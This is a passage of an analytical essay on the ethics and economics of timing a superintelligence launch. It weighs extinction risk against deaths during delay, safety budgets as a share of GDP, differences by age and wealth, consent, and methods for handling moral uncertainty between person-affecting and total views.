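The 0.28 percent limit is so low mostly because of the value these economists give to life. They set wellbeing to zero at a consumption level they call a subsistence threshold, and their results imply that people today consume roughly 47,000 times as much. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption. If American consumption is $40,000 a year, that is $17 million for each year of life, more than US agencies usually assign to an entire life. If a year of life is instead worth 6 years' consumption,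 as in Jones's work, the same calculation gives a limit of about 16 percent. The stricter limit therefore seems a poor guide to policy, though even 16 percent is far below Bostrom's 97 percent.

### Whether faster growth shortens the dangerous period

In Jones's models and in this one, nothing except AI can cause extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this assumption makes caution look safer than it is, because if dangerous technology already exists, halting technological progress would leave people exposed to its risks indefinitely.

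Suppose humanity is at a stage of development that carries a 0.5 percent chance of extinction each year and will last 40 years at the current pace. The total risk is about 18 percent. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the stage would last 20 years and the total risk would be 9.5 percent. In a 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

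Growth can also reduce the risk by making people richer. In Jones's model, richer people value their lives more relative to consumption, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Danger could therefore rise as technology improves, then fall as societies spend more on protection. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution. Faster growth brings the safer period sooner if governments respond sensibly.

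This argument works best for what the two economists call state risk, which depends on the technology that exists at a given time. Launching superintelligence looks more like a transition risk, which comes from taking the step itself. Speed doesn't affect that risk if the launch is equally dangerous whenever it happens, but increases it if rushing makes the launch more dangerous. In that case, the safest growth rate may be limited, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the newer version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary. A growth rate can be positive and still much lower than today's, so 2PM goes too far in treating the paper as a case against slowing down in general.

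The 2024 draft also applies its main result only to a balanced acceleration, in which protective technologies advance as quickly as dangerous ones. In one of its examples, safety improves on a fixed timetable regardless of how fast other technology advances, and enough acceleration reduces humanity's chance of long-term survival to zero. The current pace of AI resembles this example more than a balanced acceleration, unless AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up AI development. The theory therefore gives a good reason not to halt all progress, but much less reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

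### How much to spend on safety

A planner who intends to go ahead with AI can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts by comparing AI with Covid-19, since many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP (the value of what a country produces in a year) in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk.

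US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, eliminating a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the country produces per person in a year. But this is the value of removing the risk completely, so how much to spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

In Jones's central case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Half of this risk would remain regardless of spending. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and each further dollar would achieve less than the last. For someone who cares only about their own life, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

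Jones then adds future people equal in number to today's population, each with twice as much life ahead as the average living person. This raises the best budget to 29.5 percent of GDP. The last two rows of the table apply his formula to larger future populations. The first is roughly the number of people who would be born over a thousand years at the 2025 rate.

| Future people who count, as a multiple of today's population | Best yearly budget | Risk remaining |
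|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 1 | 29.5% of GDP | 0.56% |
| 16 | 53% of GDP | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 83% of GDP | 0.50% |

The budgets depend heavily on how much risk the money can remove. If only a fifth of the risk were removable, instead of half, the selfish budget would fall to 5.9 percent. If a full year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk, the selfish budget would be zero. Nobody has measured these quantities, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The selfish budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. With one extra population of future people included, the average rose to 18.4 percent, and the budget was zero in only 15 percent of the simulations.

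Growiec and Prettner arrive at even larger sums. With a curvature of 1, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing that fast increases eightfold in about seven years. People who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would be very poor at first, but they would only ever be about seven years behind where they could have been.

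Actual spending is far below these levels. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of around $50 million for work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020. The figure has surely grown since, but 1 percent of US GDP alone is nearly $300 billion. Safety researchers probably couldn't use that much money well right away, because there are too few of them and training more takes years. Jones's formula doesn't include this limit. The case for spending several times today's amount seems much stronger than the case for any particular share of GDP.

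*The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, attributes the low spending partly to the fact that survival is a global public good. If one country makes AI safer, every other country benefits without paying, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Companies have a similar problem, because they can sell a more capable model but can't charge the whole world for a lower risk of extinction. A planner who decides for everyone has neither problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the risk depends partly on market structure and on the institutions that shape the balance between speed and safety.

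### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Preventing extinction can be worth a lot of money even to someone who doesn't care about the distant future, as Jones's first row shows. A person who gives no weight to anyone but themselves has good reason to pay a lot to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying, whether the cause is a virus, a car crash or an AI that kills everyone.

Longtermists, who think we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future, often defend spending to prevent catastrophes by pointing to the huge number of people who might live later. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, so democratic governments can't base their policy on it. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes than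 they do.

The last row of the table, which includes a thousand future populations, shows the kind of sacrifice they have in mind. People would give up 83 percent of everything they produce for ten years, and this would lower the risk by only 0.17 percentage points more than the selfish budget would. No electorate would vote for that, but a budget of a few percent of GDP would be comparable to what Americans gave up during the pandemic.

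### One point of risk against one year of delay

Delay, like spending, can make AI safer, but at the 2025 rate 63 million people die in each year of delay. Among 8 billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths. For someone who counts only the living, removing one point of risk therefore justifies a delay of up to about 15 months, and a one-year delay has to lower the risk by about 0.8 points to be worthwhile.

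This assumes that an earlier launch would have saved everyone who dies during the delay. If it would have saved only half of them, one percentage point of risk is worth about two and a half years of delay. The launch might also have gone wrong, in which case the people who died waiting would have died anyway.

Counting deaths also ignores how much life each person loses. The average living person would lose about 40 years to extinction. If an earlier launch would have given each person who dies waiting only ten more years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about five years of delay. If it would have reversed ageing, the figure goes back to 15 months. The comparison also leaves out the chance that a war or pandemic ends humanity during the wait, and any improvement in the quality of life after launch.

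The biggest omission is everyone who hasn't been born. If 132 million people a year would be born over the next thousand years, one percentage point of extinction risk also means the loss of 1.32 billion expected future lives. On the impersonal view, removing that risk is then worth as much as preventing about 22 years of deaths at the current rate. With the billion-year future that Bostrom considered in 2003, removing it is worth a delay of 10 million years.

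Counting a thousand years of future people instead of only the living thus means that reducing risk by one percentage point justifies about 18 times as much delay, but in Jones's central case it raises the best safety budget only from about 16 percent of GDP to 53 percent. The budget cannot exceed total output, and spending removes nearly all the risk it can long before reaching that limit. The delay that a sufficiently large future could justify has no similar limit. People who disagree about future generations should therefore find it much easier to agree on a large safety budget than on a long pause.

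A large safety budget could also bring the two preferred launch dates closer together. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work reduces it by 10 percent a year. In the basic timing models, the best delay is 9.4 years for people alive today and 38 years for humanity's long-term survival, if other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction. If more money raised the rate of safety progress to 50 percent a year, the best delays would be 3.9 and 8.4 years, and both launches would be much safer. But researchers may need time with more advanced systems more than money, in which case even a very large budget would leave most of the disagreement about delay unresolved.

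## Living people differ in age, wealth and what they care about

The launch dates for people alive today are all based on an average person with 40 years left to live. Real people differ in how long they have left, how well they live and what they want besides a long life, so no single date is best for all of them.

### An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old

An 80-year-old has roughly 10 years left to live and a 20-year-old roughly 60. In the basic timing model, this makes the yearly chance of dying before launch 10 percent for the older person and about 1.7 percent for the younger one. The table uses the model's other assumptions, with safety progress of 10 percent a year.

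| Person | Years left without AI | Launch threshold | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80-year-old | 10 | 48% | None | 4 months | 4.8 years |
| Average person | 40 | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20-year-old | 60 | 13.1% | 4.0 years | 12.7 years | 17.2 years |

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If the launch comes after 12.7 years, the best date for the 20-year-old, the 80-year-old has a 28 percent chance of living to see it and a life expectancy of about 350 years instead of 700. If it comes after four months, the best date for the 80-year-old, the 20-year-old can expect about 720 years instead of almost 1,000. The date that is best for the average person isn't much of a compromise, since it lowers the 20-year-old's life expectancy by about 13 years and the 80-year-old's by about 250.

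The best launch dates for the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old are even further apart under real death rates. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, so they only need the launch to come before they start to age. Suppose the yearly risk of death stays at 0.07 percent until age 30 and then doubles every eight years, roughly as in rich countries. The 20-year-old's best delay is then about 24 years if the AI risk starts at 20 percent, and 28 years if it starts at 50 percent. The 80-year-old would still launch at once in the first case and after two and a half years in the second.

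Illness can matter more than age. In the basic model, someone with two years left to live should want an immediate launch at any risk up to about 82 percent, whether they are 30 or 90.

### Wealth and access to treatment

People with hard lives have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. For example, suppose a poor person and a comfortable person each have 40 years left and discount the future at 3 percent a year. A successful launch would make each year of life five times as good for the poor person and 1.25 times as good for the comfortable one. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is 4.7 years for the poor person and 9.2 years for the comfortable one.

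Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average. Their youth is therefore not a reason to expect them to be more patient. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, but the gap in average remaining years is much smaller.

All of this assumes that everyone would get the treatments. A reader of Bostrom's post asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Humanity's average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. If 1 percent of people got the treatments and nothing changed for the rest, launching would raise average life expectancy only if the risk were below about 25 percent, compared with 97 percent when everyone benefits. Even below that limit, the other 99 percent would risk death and gain nothing. The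 poor therefore have the strongest interest in an early launch only if its benefits reach them, and Bostrom leaves out most questions about how the benefits would be distributed.

### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It goes further than the point that a hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Bostrom imagines a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so the money would help them as much as it would help the poor person. A prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person.

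Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch. The poor and the sick gain more from success and lose less from failure. The sick and the old may also die during a delay that improves everyone else's chances.

Giving more weight to the old or the young can change the best delay considerably. Suppose half the population are 80 and half are 20, with the lifespans in the table and a starting risk of 50 percent. If everyone's expected years count equally, the best delay is 4.2 years. It falls to 2.4 years if the old count double, and rises to 6.8 years if the young do. A prioritarian therefore has to decide whether the old or the young are worse off, which can be judged in several ways.

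| What makes someone worse off | Who gets priority | Effect on the best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Having fewer years left | The old | Shorter |
| Having lived fewer years so far | The young | Longer |
| Having a shorter life in total | Depends on future medicine | Shorter or longer |
| Being at risk of dying before about 70 | The young | Longer |

Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived fewer years gives someone a stronger claim. He describes a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because they have lived less. If we compare whole lives, their claims are equal, since both will die at 30 without the medicine. This seems convincing, and comparing whole lives also explains why most people would save a 20-year-old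 before an 80-year-old.

But it is less clear what judging people by their whole lives implies about AI. Bostrom concludes that in rich countries this measure mostly gives priority to older people, and so favours an earlier launch, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. He suggests that people now around 80 may have the shortest total lives. At today's death rates, however, an 80-year-old can expect to reach 90 and a 20-year-old only 80, because the 80-year-old has already survived the risks of earlier ages. For the old to be worse off, medicine would have to add more than ten years to the life of today's 20-year-old without the help of superintelligence. The basic timing model includes no such progress. If Bostrom relies on it to give older people priority, he should also include it when he calculates how much people lose by delay, and that would be a reason to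 wait longer.

### Is a life complete at seventy?

On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer than that adds little. Adopting this view would change the calculation more than any set of weights. With the realistic death rates above, a 20-year-old can already expect to live about 47 of the 50 years before they turn 70, and a successful launch would raise that to about 49. If life got no better in other ways, they should choose a launch over no launch only if the risk was below about 4 percent. If each year became twice as good, the limit would be about 52 percent. The 80-year-old, who has already had a full life, would have little to gain or lose. Since only the young would have much at stake, the best launch date would be considerably later.

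Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because they confuse being old with what usually comes with it, such as illness, pain and loneliness. If AI restored an 80-year-old's health, and their friends were healthy too, it is hard to see why further years should be worth less to them. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who would make decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live, and patients still alive a year later were even less willing to give up time.

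This is good evidence that life after 70 is valuable to the people living it, but it doesn't refute a view about fairness that medical ethicists call "fair innings". On that view, an 80-year-old may value another year as much as anyone, but a 20-year-old has a stronger claim to reach a normal lifespan because they haven't yet had one. Bostrom distinguishes the two views and points out that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years. But nobody will live to 500 before the launch. When someone chooses the launch date, the people at risk of missing a normal lifespan will mostly be young, so the fairness view still favours waiting.

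### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Bostrom's post that ordinary people want things that a count of quality-adjusted life-years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. People with these wishes lose something if the wishes aren't fulfilled, so the calculation omits part of what is good for people alive now.

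Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to launch later, but people also love their parents and grandparents, which is a reason to launch earlier. In the paper he guesses that the two roughly cancel out. (If old people get extra weight because they are worse off, the younger relatives they care about get a little extra weight too.) He agreed that the wish for the world not to end would need its own analysis, which he had put off. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining things and improving their minds, and he noted that most people already don't understand most technology.

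The answer about families works only for relatives who are already alive. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandson's sake while he wants an earlier one for hers. But if the grandchildren she hopes for haven't been born, they can't want an earlier launch for her sake. Häggström similarly complains that Bostrom's analysis entirely leaves out his concern for future generations. The answer about understanding is also incomplete, because someone might understand a new world very well with AI's help and still prefer to live in the old one.

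Some people don't want the main benefit, a much longer life. Another reader of Bostrom's post pointed out that most societies give extreme longevity no priority, and asked what the model implies for people who place no value on it. If they would welcome lives twice as good but not longer, the launch threshold in the basic model falls from 18.6 to 9.6 percent, and the best delay when risk starts at 20 percent rises from 8 months to 7 years. If they wanted neither better nor longer lives, no level of risk would be worth taking.

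People who would give up more of their life expectancy for future generations prefer a later launch. A reader who recalculated the launch dates found that, for people willing to give up a tenth, the launch moved back by at least 4 years in every scenario, and often by 10 to 20. For people willing to give up half, it moved back by at least 28 years. Even then, they could expect to live more than 550 years if the risk started at 20 percent or less.

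One defender of the paper doubted that many people would give up so much. This defender thought that counting people's welfare and counting their preferences would give much the same result, because people are having fewer children and politics is mostly about the living. A critic replied by imagining that everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, and was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe. The two claims are compatible, because someone can choose to have no children and still be horrified at the thought that no more will ever be born.

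These objections apply to a narrow measure of welfare, not to the person-affecting view itself. Someone can care only about people alive now and still hold that it is bad for those people if their children die or if humanity ends against their wishes. Counting these harms would favor a later launch.

### Killing everyone or killing nearly everyone

A reader of Bostrom's post based an objection on the fact that his probability of catastrophe can also represent the share of people killed. In the launch-or-never model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 97 percent of people, if survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. With 8.2 billion people alive, the certain deaths would mean killing almost 8 billion people so that about 250 million could live far longer. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about later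 generations should think the 97 percent chance of everyone dying is worse.

The reader added that the same applies to the timing models. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work reduces it by 5 percent a year, the best launch date for living people comes when the risk is still 32 percent. In the other version of the deal, that launch would kill 2.6 billion people.

Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. He also pointed out that a lottery gives everyone the same chance but leads to very unequal outcomes, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

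The point about inequality has some force. When everyone faces the same risk of dying together, nobody lives for centuries because others died, so the shared gamble may not be as monstrous as the certain death of 97 percent. The distinction between killing and allowing progress helps less. Suppose the developers intend no harm but know that their system will accidentally kill 97 percent of people. They would only be letting technology progress, in Bostrom's sense, yet hardly anyone would think they should launch.

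This objection is mainly to adding up years of life across different people, which lets enormous gains for a few make up for the deaths of everyone else. A person-affecting view doesn't have to do that. It could, for example, give each person a claim against being killed that no number of extra years for others can outweigh. But part of the objection does apply to the view itself, because the reason for preferring an outcome with 250 million survivors is that they could have descendants. Someone who counts only the living can't use that reason unless the living care whether there are descendants.

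### Who may take the risk

Even if a launch were in everyone's interest, someone would still have to decide to go ahead. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a bridge that has started to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks first, and a sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström acknowledges that the benefits of AI are far larger than five minutes saved, but the possible losses are far larger too, and the companies haven't asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

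Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. Häggström accepts that this rule can't simply be extended to all of humanity. Giving everyone a veto would make any project that affects many people impossible, but without one, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his 2026 essay, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He calls Bostrom's failure to mention consent a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset".

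Kulveit had made a similar complaint, that the surgery comparison left the decision to a social planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the options can still help them choose. He also expects the actual decision about AI to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is useful to ask what different people should push for. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but Bostrom's comparison also supports Häggström's demand, because if the patient has the final say, a surgeon may not operate on someone who refuses, even if the operation would add decades to their life.

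Unlike a patient who refuses surgery, a majority that voted to delay AI would impose its choice on people who can't wait. Most voters are much younger than 80, so if everyone voted out of self-interest, the old and the terminally ill would probably lose.

Barnett, who defends Bostrom's paper, argues that a pause would gravely harm billions of people, including the parents of those who call for it. If someone held a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation, the patient's death would be a harm, and Barnett sees a government ban on faster AI the same way. A critic answered that people don't usually have a right to the results of research that nobody has done yet. A factory whose pollution causes cancer has harmed its victims, but an agency that turns down a grant for cancer research has not, even if the research would have led to a cure. A ban seems to fall between these cases. It actively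 prevents work that others want to do, but it does so because the work might kill people who never agreed to the risk, which isn't true of an ordinary operation. Barnett accepts that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

People also disagree about what "low" means. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested calling the highest extinction risk that a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter", and his own is 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. At 2 percent each, 35 releases would bring the chance of extinction to just over half. A vote would therefore have to set a limit on the total risk.

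The demand for consent doesn't depend on how one measures welfare or on whether future people count. Only living people can vote, so this demand protects later generations only as far as living people care about them.

### If nobody alive cared about the future

We can test the person-affecting view itself by supposing that nobody alive minds what happens after their death and that everyone agrees to the launch. The objections about preferences and consent then no longer apply, and the remaining question is whether the end of humanity would be bad for any reason beyond the deaths of the people alive at the time.

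One reader of Bostrom's post applied the same reasoning to our ancestors. Suppose people in 1900 could have taken a gamble with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone and a 10 percent chance of giving each of them 1,400 years. The gamble would have raised their life expectancy, so if only their own years counted, they should have accepted it, and we would almost certainly never have been born. Someone who counts only the people alive at the time can reply that this would have wronged nobody, since we wouldn't have existed to miss anything. That reply is consistent, but many people will find it hard to believe, and measuring the ancestors' welfare better wouldn't solve the problem if they didn't care about us.

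The same reader compared the view to that of a sociopath who will kill anyone to stay alive. This is unfair, because a person-affecting view can give every living person's death equal weight, and some people hold it because they want to help others as much as possible. Barnett defends the view by arguing that if every potential person counts fully, the living become a rounding error, which he considers a ghastly way to think about them. But one can reject that and still give future people some weight. Someone who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations still puts the living far ahead.

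## Choosing a pace when unsure which view is right

Many people are drawn to both views. They think human extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive, but they can't accept that a child dying of cancer today hardly matters next to people who might live in a million years. They face moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct rather than about the facts. Their credence in a view is how likely they think it is to be true.

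Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent today, safety work reduces it by 10 percent a year, and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year. In the basic timing models, the best delay is about 8 months for people alive today and 29 years for humanity's long-term survival. Someone who finds both views equally credible still has to choose one date.

### What each method needs

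The simplest method is to follow the view one finds most credible. But Newberry and Ord (2021) point out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that the answer then depends on how one divides up the views. Suppose someone has 30 percent credence in presentism and 10 percent in each of seven impersonal views that differ only in detail. Presentism is the view they find most credible, so they would launch after 8 months, even though they are 70 percent sure that this is much too soon.

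Another method is to maximise expected moral value, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord examine in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). One multiplies each option's value on each view by one's credence in that view and adds up the results for each option. This takes account of how much is at stake on each view, but it requires a common scale for comparing value across views.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, illustrate the difficulty using a choice between 4 people at a wellbeing of 50 and 16 people at 25. The larger population is 25 points worse on the average view and 200 points better on the total view, so equal credence in the two views seems to favour it. But multiplying all the average view's numbers by a million doesn't change how that view ranks outcomes, and equal credence then favours the smaller population.

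The moral parliament is meant to work without a common scale. Bostrom (2009) proposed it as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. Each view gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that an option with 10 percent of the votes has a 10 percent chance of winning. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority. Other philosophers replace the voting with bargaining theory from economics.

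| Method | What it needs besides credences |
|---|---|
| Follow the most credible view | A way to tell one view from another |
| Maximise expected moral value | How good each option is on each view, on a common scale |
| Moral parliament | How good each option is on each view, a voting rule and a list of decisions to vote on |
| Bargaining | How good each option is on each view, and what happens if there is no deal |

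### How a small credence can settle the date

A natural way to put presentism and the total view on a common scale is to assume that they value a year of a living person's life equally and disagree only about whether future people count as well. Greaves and Ord show that on this scale the total view can determine the right choice even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

In one example, humanity will last another million years, with 7 billion people born per century. People alive now can reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if each gives up 0.1 percent of their lifetime wellbeing. The total view favours this sacrifice 99 times as strongly as presentism opposes it. Anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1 percent of their credence in presentism should therefore make the sacrifice.

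The same thing happens to the launch date. Suppose 132 million children are born each year after a successful launch, and each has a life worth as much as the 1,400 years Bostrom assumes for people alive today. The table shows the best delay if the births continue for a thousand years (about 16 future people for every living one) or for a billion years.

| Credence in the total view | Births for a thousand years | Births for a billion years |
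|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1 in a million | 8 months | 23.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 months | 29 years |
| 1% | 1.8 years | 29 years |
| 10% | 9.1 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 29 years |
| 100% | 23.5 years | 29 years |

With the shorter future, the date depends on how credible one finds the total view. With the longer one, it hardly matters whether one's credence is 1 in 10,000 or 100 percent. (The total view also counts living people, which is why its own best date is earlier than 29 years when the future is short.)

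Barnett objected that counting every potential person turns the living into a rounding error, and he says he would reject such a view even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does. Under moral uncertainty, though, potential people would still outweigh the living unless he was almost certain that the total view is false. Greaves and Ord doubt that anyone should be that certain. They suggest a credence of at least about 1 percent in the total view, because every known theory of population ethics has implications that are hard to accept.

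Large numbers can also count against survival. On a critical-level view, a huge population with welfare below the critical level is a huge loss. Greaves and Ord show that a 40 percent credence in the total view and a 10 percent credence in a view with a critical level of 50 are together equivalent to a 50 percent credence in a view with a critical level of 10. If future people had welfare below 10, a larger future population would strengthen the case against preserving it. A larger population could also count against survival on a view that counts bad lives but not good ones. But if 99 percent of future people had good lives and 1 percent had equally bad ones, that view would have to be more than 98 times as credible as the total view to outweigh it.

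### Can we ignore small credences?

Philosophers call a decision method fanatical if a tiny chance of something enormously valuable can determine the choice. In Bostrom's example of Pascal's mugging, an unarmed man asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any amount of happiness you name in return. However unlikely his story is, you can name an amount large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people think you should keep the wallet, and conclude that expected value is an unreliable guide when the chances are extremely small.

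People sensibly insure their homes, although the chance that they will ever claim is well under 1 percent. Greaves and Ord think acting on a 1 percent credence in the total view is more like buying that insurance than like handing over money in Pascal's mugging. A rule against acting on one-in-a-million chances would therefore bring the date back to 8 months for someone whose credence in the total view is one in a million, but wouldn't change it for someone whose credence is 1 percent.

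Such a rule also has drawbacks. Newberry and Ord cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who showed that every way of handling uncertainty has at least one of three flaws: it lets tiny chances of huge gains determine its choices, it refuses even enormous gains to avoid a slightly lower chance of success, or it prefers some option A to B, B to C, and C to A. Greaves and Ord accept that some readers will see the power of the total view as a reason to give up expected moral value altogether.

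### Giving both views equal stakes

One can instead keep expected value but stop either view from gaining influence merely because it counts more people. For a launch after t years, the timing models gave the life expectancy of people alive today, E(t), and humanity's chance of a good future, V(t). Launching today gives 1,120 years and 80 percent. Dividing by these figures makes an immediate launch worth 1 on both views, so an even split means choosing the date that maximises

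W(t) = ½ × E(t)/1,120 + ½ × V(t)/0.8

The best delay is about 6.6 years. At that point, waiting another year would make living people lose about 1.2 percent of the value of an immediate launch and would raise humanity's chance of a good future by the same proportion.

| Launch after | Life expectancy of people alive today | Chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1,121 years | 81.3% |
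| 6.6 years | 1,075 years | 89.4% |
| 29 years | 692 years | 96.2% |

The compromise is much closer to 8 months than to 29 years because the early years of delay improve humanity's chances the most and reduce living people's life expectancy the least. Waiting 6.6 years gives more than half of the possible improvement and reduces life expectancy by only 4 percent. Waiting the remaining 22 years would reduce it by another 383 years.

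But nothing in either view tells us to set the value of an immediate launch at 1. We could instead give each view's worst date a value of 0 and its best date a value of 1. Here are the results for an even split:

| How the views are scaled | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Immediate launch is worth 1 on both views | 6.6 years |
| Worst date 0, best date 1, among dates from 8 months to 29 years | 10.6 years |
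| The same, but including the option of never launching | 5.6 years |
| Each life counts equally, with births for a thousand years | 20 years |
| Each life counts equally, with births for a billion years | 29 years |

Including the option of never launching brings the date forward by five years, which is odd because both views rank that option last. Adding it stretches the scale for humanity's survival more than the scale for life expectancy, so each percentage point of survival counts for less. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe the same effect in a choice between grants, where adding a cruel and useless experiment on rats can change which good project wins. They suggest setting the scale using only options that no other option beats on every view. That would exclude never launching and give 10.6 years.

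The 6.6-year date also depends on a judgement about value. Maximising W(t) is the same as maximising E(t) + 1,400 × V(t), which treats humanity's whole future as worth 1,400 years of life for each person now alive, whether that future contains 132 billion people or a million times as many. With 132 billion, there are 16 future people for every living one, and each counts about a sixteenth as much as a living person. Someone who thinks that weight is too low or too high has a reason to reject the date, even if their credence is evenly split.

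Any mistake in the dates being combined also affects the compromise date. Replacing Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year with the actual rate of 0.8 percent raises the best delay for an even split from 6.6 years to about 16. This changes the delay more than switching between any of the first three scales in the table does.

### Giving each view its own share of influence

Bargaining doesn't require a common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a solution by the mathematician John Nash. For each option, they take each view's gain over having no deal, raise it to the power of one's credence in that view, and multiply the results. They then choose the option with the highest product. Multiplying all of one view's values by a million multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the choice stays the same and the view doesn't gain influence from its higher stakes.

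Bargaining does, however, require an assumption about what happens without a deal, and moral views don't have any real fallback. For an even split, the possibilities include:

- **A coin toss between 8 months and 29 years:** the bargain is a delay of about 10.6 years.
- **No launch, ever:** the bargain is about 5.8 years.
- **An immediate launch:** the bargain is about 11 months, because people alive today would be worse off with any delay longer than about 16 months.

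The coin toss seems the fairest fallback, because it gives each view's preferred date the same chance of being chosen. It is also close to Newberry and Ord's parliament. Delegates for both views would do better by agreeing on any single date between about 6 and 16.5 years away than by tossing the coin. If companies are racing, an immediate launch may be a more realistic prediction, but using it as the fallback would make the answer to a moral question depend partly on the race.

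Shares of influence are easiest to apply to money. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) starts by giving each view a share of a person's resources equal to the person's credence in it, then lets the views trade. In one example, a donor is torn between the total view and a view on which having children is wrong. Spending half the money on fertility treatment and half on contraception would achieve nothing, so spending it all on malaria nets is better on both views. A donor torn over the pace of AI could similarly waste money by funding campaigns both to speed it up and to slow it down. Safety research would be a better use of the money because it can make the launch safer and shorten the wait.

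A compromise between the views can also cover several decisions at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who must decide both whether to kill one person to save two and whether to fund homeless support or work on extinction risk. Taken separately, each decision comes down to a coin toss between two equally credible views, but if the decisions are taken together, the person can follow each view on the decision that matters more under that view. A compromise over AI could likewise combine a later launch with much more spending on medicine for people who might otherwise die waiting.

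The disadvantage of bargaining is that the answer depends on which decisions one considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, and it is one reason they tentatively preferred a version of expected moral value in their 2019 draft. In the version published in 2024, they no longer thought bargaining was clearly inferior. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that one should combine all the decisions a person can make at the same time. That works for one donor, but different people usually set launch dates and medical budgets, and they may not be able to make the trade.

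### Being unsure is different from giving future people less weight

Someone might be confident that future people matter less than living ones, rather than unsure which view is right. Suppose Ann has 10 percent credence in the total view and 90 percent in presentism, while Ben is certain that each future person counts a tenth as much as a living one. If Ann maximises expected moral value and counts lives one by one, she and Ben choose the same date, because her 10 percent credence multiplies the value of future lives by a tenth, as Ben's weighting does.

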